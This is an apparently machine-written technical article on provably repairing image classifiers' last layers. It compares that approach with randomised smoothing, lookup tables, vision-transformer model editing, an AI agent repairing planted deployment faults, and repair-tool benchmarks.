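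Lines may be more promising than boxes for a large extractor. The factor of 28 arises because the calculation treats all 768 inputs as independent. But along a line from a clear photograph to a foggy one, all pixels change together, so the output of the first linear layer is an exact linear function of the position on the line. An engineer could also cut the line into short segments and bound each one separately. If the fog changes no pixel by more than 100 steps, 50 segments are enough to keep every pixel within one step of a segment's midpoint. The last-layer program would then need one set of constraints per segment, and a program of that size is well within what PRoViT has handled. It would take experiments to find out whether the bounds on each segment are tight enough.

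### Statistical certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids bounding the layers altogether, so it works for networks of ImageNet size. The system adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy receives that label. If p is above one half, the vote gives the same label to every image within a distance of

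σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is 0.64.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the system estimates a lower bound from samples. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. The number of samples also limits the certified distance. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, that distance is only about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence.

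For an image with 150,528 values, changing every value by one step amounts to a distance of 1.52. With σ = 0.5, a certificate that covers all changes of up to one step per value needs p to be about 0.999. That is demanding, but the calculation does not get harder as the network gets deeper. Fog is too large a change to certify, since changing every value by a tenth of the full range amounts to a distance of 39.

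An engineer could combine smoothing with last-layer repair by adding the feature vectors of noisy copies to the repair set. Certification would then need fresh noise, because the repair has already fitted the first copies. The certificate would apply to the vote over noisy copies, not to a single run of the repaired network, so the deployed system would have to run the extractor many times for each image. The frozen extractor might also produce poor features under heavy noise, which no choice of last layer could make up for.

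### The gap between lists and regions

The largest pointwise repair covered 10,000 images on a model with 306.5 million parameters, and another on the same model covered 2,000 different photographs. The largest region repair covered 50 boxes on a model with 51.9 million parameters. The larger model takes images with 12 times as many pixel values, and its feature extractor was not trained to make proofs easy. No one seems to have published a provable last-layer repair over any region of full-size ImageNet photographs, even a single line.

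The region guarantees published in 2026 are for other kinds of problem. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* covers decisions about people, *WARP* covers stored representations of sentences, and Lv and colleagues cover control systems. They reuse the features of a safety certificate from one part of a system's state space in another part, and solve a linear program for the last layer alone. Their method uses a grid of points, which would be impossible with 150,528 pixel values.

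## Comparisons with lookup tables, fine-tuning and model editing

If the repair set is finite, an engineer can guarantee a repair without a proof by editing the network with any method, running it on every image in the set and keeping the edit only if every label is correct. An edit that passes has the same guarantee as a solution of the linear program, which is why Nawas and colleagues count their fine-tuning variant as provable.

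The case for the linear program therefore has to rest on something other than correctness on the list.

### A table of right answers

A lookup table provides this guarantee with the least computation and leaves the network unchanged. It stores each repair image with its correct label. If an incoming image is identical to a stored one, the system returns the stored label. Otherwise, it runs the network as before.

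Tao and colleagues compared a lookup table of this kind with three repair tools on 100 foggy MNIST digits. The three networks they used initially got 5% to 15% of the digits right. Two of the tools, APRNN and PRDNN, edited inner layers here, so the experiment does not test last-layer repair. The third, REASSURE, adds a small patch network for each linear region that contains a repair image. All four methods corrected all 100 digits on every network. The table gives the range over the three networks, with drawdown and generalisation in percentage points.

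| Method | Drawdown | Generalisation | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRNN | 1.28 to 2.72 | 19.1 to 31.5 | 5 to 372 s |
| PRDNN | 2.13 to 9.55 | 6.6 to 23.3 | 11 to 187 s |
| REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 490 to 15,356 s |
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 | Under 1 s |

Both of the lookup table's results are zero because every image outside the table goes to the original network, so results on those images get neither better nor worse. If one pixel of a stored image changes by a single step, the table no longer applies to it. The table adds little running time. Classifying 10,000 digits took 0.26 seconds with it and 0.20 seconds without it.

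REASSURE got the same two zeros with much more overhead. In another experiment, it repaired 500 linear regions of a network with 150,210 parameters. The repaired network had 318 million parameters and took a minute to classify one image.

### What the linear program adds

A lookup table would be the better tool if correctness on the list were all that mattered. Four arguments still favor repair, some more strongly than others.

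A linear program provably finds the smallest edit, but this guarantee matters only if small edits do little harm. Tao and colleagues describe the size of the edit as a proxy for drawdown, and that proxy failed in the DeiT repair of 1,200 images.

The repair method can also prove that no repair exists and identify the conflicting images, which fine-tuning cannot do. A lookup table does not detect such conflicts because it accepts any labels, including wrong ones.

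The reply about regions is weaker than it looks, because a lookup rule can cover a region even though checking its images one by one is impossible. Tao and colleagues built a rule that uses a linear-program solver to test whether an incoming image lies in a listed polytope, and returns the stored label if it does. The rule was ready instantly, but testing each image against the polytopes made the system much slower. Testing a box takes far less computation, since it only compares each pixel with two limits. The 50 TinyImageNet boxes that PREPARED repaired would need about 1.2 million comparisons per image, a small amount of work compared with running a network with 51.9 million parameters. Such a rule would give the same guarantee on those boxes with no drawdown.

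Unlike a lookup table, APRNN can also generalise. In the experiment on rotated eights, the lookup rule did not improve accuracy on other images. APRNN raised accuracy on foggy eights outside the repair set from 36.5% to 97.5%. An engineer who collects 700 foggy street signs wants the classifier to recognise new ones too, and a lookup table can't help with that.

This gain is the strongest practical reason to prefer a last-layer repair to a lookup table, but researchers have only measured it, and no theorem guarantees it.

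| | Lookup table | Last-layer fine-tuning until all images pass | Last-layer linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the repair set | Always | If it stops | If a solution exists |
| Certain to stop | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can prove that no last-layer repair exists | No | No | Yes |
| Smallest edit | No edit at all | No | Yes |
| Drawdown | Zero by design | Measured | Measured |
| Generalisation | Zero by design | Measured | Measured |

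Protected images turn part of the drawdown row into a guarantee, but only for those images.

A system could also combine the methods, using a last-layer repair for its effect on similar images and a lookup table for the few images that make the linear program infeasible.

### Editing vision transformers without a proof

Research on model editing developed around language models, where the usual task is to change one stored fact. Its standard measures closely resemble those of provable repair. Reliability is whether the edit works on the edited example, generalisation is whether it works on similar examples, and locality is whether the model's behaviour on other inputs stays the same.

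Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, edit ViT-B/16 and a smaller relative. They freeze the last layer and change the feature extractor, the reverse of last-layer repair. To find the best place to edit, they took 100 photographs of volleyballs that the model had labelled "basketball" and fine-tuned three neighbouring blocks at a time. Tuning the feed-forward networks (the two-layer networks inside each block) in blocks 8 to 10 gave the best balance between generalisation and locality. Tuning the attention layers did more damage to predictions on unrelated images.

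A second network, called a hypernetwork, then decides which weights in those three blocks to change for a particular image. Its training needs no real errors:

1. Paste a patch from an unrelated photograph onto an ordinary one, which tends to shift the model's prediction.
2. Let the hypernetwork choose a set of weights.
3. Fine-tune only those weights for five steps, to bring back the prediction for the original photograph.
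4. Adjust the hypernetwork so that its choice restores the prediction better and uses fewer weights.

This takes about nine hours on one GPU. To correct a real error, the editor passes the image to the hypernetwork and fine-tunes the chosen weights on the correct label. At the sparsest setting, the edit changes 0.83% of the model's parameters, about the same share as the whole last layer of ViT-B/16.

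Yang and colleagues tested the method on 2,354 photographs in 16 groups, such as volleyballs mistaken for basketballs, and on 1,952 AI-generated images. They made each edit with a single image and used the others in its group to measure generalisation. Most of the methods they compared corrected the chosen image nearly 100% of the time. Fine-tuning stopped once the loss fell below 0.01, which corresponds to a probability above 99% for the correct label, so an edit that reached this point has in effect the same guarantee as a pointwise repair of one image. The methods differed in their effect on other images, and the hypernetwork gave the best trade-off. Results improved with two or three images from the same group per edit. They left larger batches for future work, whereas PRoViT has repaired thousands of images at once.

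Their locality test is also harsher than the usual drawdown test. They argue that most ImageNet validation images are too far from a decision boundary to reveal damage, so they selected 2,071 images close to one. Nobody seems to have tested PRoViT's repairs on such images, where its very low drawdown might be higher.

In *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025) edit the attention layers instead, which they found influence a vision transformer's predictions more than the feed-forward networks do. Their method identifies the attention heads most responsible for an error and removes the features those heads contribute. It then learns a projection matrix that adjusts the image representation to limit the effect on unrelated images. They report better generalisation and locality than earlier editors. This need not conflict with the finding that tuning attention layers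 does damage, because a precise change to an influential part of the network may work well even if less precise changes there do harm.

The projection step may be close to last-layer repair. If a matrix P multiplies the final feature vector v, the class scores become W(Pv) + b. Replacing the last layer's weights W with WP gives the same scores, so this step alone would be a last-layer edit.

### A last-layer baseline for one image

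Yang and colleagues compared their method with nine others, including several from language models, but none of the nine edits the last layer. A simple baseline would be easy to add, because repairing one image does not require a solver.

Let v be the image's feature vector and g its current margin, which is negative. To reach a margin of m, add a · v to the weights of the correct class and subtract a · v from the weights of the class that beats it, where

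a = (m − g) / (2 v · v)

This works if no third class outscores "sign". For the foggy street sign in the opening example, v is (1, 0.5), g is −1 and v · v is 1.25. A margin of 0.1 requires a = 1.1 / 2.5 = 0.44. The "sign" weights become (1.44, 2.22) and the "mailbox" weights become (2.56, −0.22), so the photograph scores 2.55 for "sign" and 2.45 for "mailbox".

The real mailbox at (1, 0.3), which the earlier edit broke, is still classified correctly, with scores of 2.494 for "mailbox" and 2.106 for "sign". On any other image with features u, the edit shifts the difference between the two scores by 2a(v · u), so it has the most effect on images with similar features. This helps when images with similar features have the same label, but causes drawdown when they don't. Experiments are needed to measure how often each case occurs and whether a hypernetwork does better than this baseline.

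### Faults that a last-layer repair cannot reach

A classifier may also fail because of a fault introduced when an engineer moved it to a new system. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted such faults in vision models and asked an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, to find and undo them. The agent could read the weights and run the model up to 50 times on small batches, but it could not use gradients. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least 80% of the lost accuracy on test images the agent never saw.

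In the first round, the agent was told that a fault existed. Each of seven kinds of fault was planted three times in ResNet-50 and three times in ViT-B/16, and the agent repaired 41 of the 42 models. It failed on a ViT-B/16 with shuffled channels inside one block.

Six of the seven faults lie outside the last layer:

- Three change the image before it reaches the network, by reversing the colour channels, inverting the brightness or rotating the picture by 90 degrees.
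- Three change weights inside the feature extractor, by flipping filters, storing a weight array with its axes in the wrong order or shuffling the input channels of a layer.

The seventh writes noise over eight rows of a randomly chosen weight array, which could be anywhere in the model. A last-layer repair cannot undo any of the other six, because the features are already wrong when they reach the last layer, and at best the repair could learn to use those wrong features.

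Li and colleagues tried something similar, comparing an agent with a toolbox of standard scripts, one of which refits the last layer on 500 labelled images. On the five kinds of fault that the toolbox did not cover, the median share of ViT-B/16's lost accuracy recovered was at most 17% for the best script or pair of scripts and 86% to 100% for the agent. A refit on more data might do better, because 500 images cannot cover all 1,000 classes.

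A pointwise guarantee can mean very little, as the same 500 images show. ViT-B/16's last layer can fit any labels on up to 769 images if their feature vectors are affinely independent. If the 500 images meet this condition, the linear program would find a repair and correctly certify all of them, but the model would still receive pictures sideways or with inverted colours and fail on most images outside the 500.

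Later rounds used image segmentation and object detection, and four of the faults in them were in a final layer. One shifted the class outputs by one place, one swapped pairs of classes, one raised the score for "background", and one reordered the coordinates of the predicted boxes. The agent repaired all 12 of these models. For the raised background score, two of the three agents needed no labels. The biases of such a layer should add up to about zero after training, so these agents added them up, got 6.03, and subtracted that from the background bias, which was in fact too high by 6.

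Even for these faults, the smallest edit may be the wrong one. Undoing a shift in the class outputs means moving every row of weights back by one place, which is a large change. A linear program would search for a smaller change that works on the listed images, and nothing would require it to restore the classes missing from those images.

The agent did less well when it had to decide whether a fault existed. It repaired 14 of 24 faulty classifiers in that round and missed four small faults, all in ViT-B/16. Over all 183 runs, it repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 sound ones. Fine-tuning every layer lowered the accuracy of sound classifiers by 1.9 to 13 points.

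A script can do much of this without an agent. Li and colleagues wrote one after seeing the faults and the agent's solutions, and it repaired 30 of 48 segmentation and detection models, while the agent repaired 33. But on five new kinds of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired only 4. The agent did better because it could work out an unfamiliar cause, a step that provable repair leaves to the engineer. It makes sense to rule out a deployment fault before collecting a repair set. If the original model is available, comparing the deployed model with it is usually enough.

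Agents also edit classifiers on request, for example to stop a model from confusing two classes. In a benchmark by Ropinski and Kranz that Li and colleagues describe, the agents almost always made rank-one changes to the final layer, which shift each class's weights by a multiple of one shared vector. The single-image formula above also makes a rank-one change. The edited networks were three to four points less accurate than the unedited network. PRoViT's linear program lost far less accuracy on vision transformers, but the tasks were different.

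### How repair tools fare under common tests

Most repair tools come with experiments designed by their developers. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 of these tools under the same conditions on five image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. It uses separate images for repair, choosing settings and final testing, because some earlier studies had used test images in the repair.

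The tools fall into three groups according to what they change. Model-level tools retrain or fine-tune the whole network, layer-level tools change chosen layers or add to the structure, and neuron-level tools adjust individual weights. The table gives averages. "Errors fixed" is the share of the original model's test errors that the edited model corrects, and "new errors" is the share of all test images that go from right to wrong.

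| Type of tool | Errors fixed | New errors | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Neuron-level | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |
| Layer-level | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |

Tools fixed more than 5% of the errors without losing accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases, ten of which involved model-level tools. Tools that made large changes tended to fix more errors but also introduce more. One retraining method fixed 36% of the errors but introduced new ones on 12% of the test images.

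Results were worst on large models. Neither of the two layer-level tools worked on a 249-layer convolutional network for ImageNet. One ran out of memory, and the other, REASSURE, needs at least three consecutive fully connected layers. Arachne, a neuron-level tool that searches for better weights, fixed about 0.3% of the errors.

These results provide little evidence about last-layer linear programs. PRDNN and APRNN appear in the study's list of 36 published methods but not among the 16 it tested, and PRoViT is not on the list. The task was also harder in one respect, because the study counted ordinary errors across all classes, which need not have anything in common, whereas PRoViT's generalisation test used corrupted images from the repaired classes.

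Their measure of new errors would still be useful for last-layer repair because drawdown is a net figure. A loss of ten correct labels may come from 1,000 new errors and 990 corrections, and a user who has learned when to trust the old model would notice those new errors.

### What a fair head-to-head would need

*RepTran* directly compares provable repair with a method that offers no proofs. The method scores the feed-forward weights of a vision transformer by how much they seem to contribute to an error, then adjusts the highest-scoring ones by differential evolution, a search that repeatedly mutates a population of candidate solutions and keeps the best. The search rewards correct labels but does not require every label to be correct, so it gives no guarantee even on the repair set.

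On 18 tasks built from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, *RepTran* corrected an average of 74.7% of the targeted errors on images outside the repair set. Arachne, applied to the same feed-forward networks, corrected 17.1%. The tasks were small, with 14 to 56 misclassified images to repair and 8 to 42 to test on.

The experiments also include all three variants of PRoViT, which edit only the final layer. Each task has at most 56 misclassified images to repair, so the comparison provides little evidence about larger repairs.

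A fair test would give every method the same vision transformer, repair images and ordinary images to protect. It would also put similar effort into tuning each method's settings, which may not have happened for the fine-tuning baselines so far. Every edit would have to pass a final check on the whole repair set, and the results would include the runs that failed. The repair sets should range from one image, the scale at which model editors work, to the thousands that PRoViT can handle.

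A comparison should test each method on new photographs of the repaired classes, ordinary images close to a decision boundary, and corrupted photographs of other classes, which would reveal whether a model has just learned to favour the repaired labels. None of these images should be a version of a photograph in the repair set. Counting the images whose predicted labels change from right to wrong would show damage that drawdown hides.

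The test should also include two baselines that need little compute. A lookup table would show how useful the guarantee is on its own, and last-layer fine-tuning with protected images would show how much of the benefit comes from the solver. None of the studies described here meets all of these conditions.
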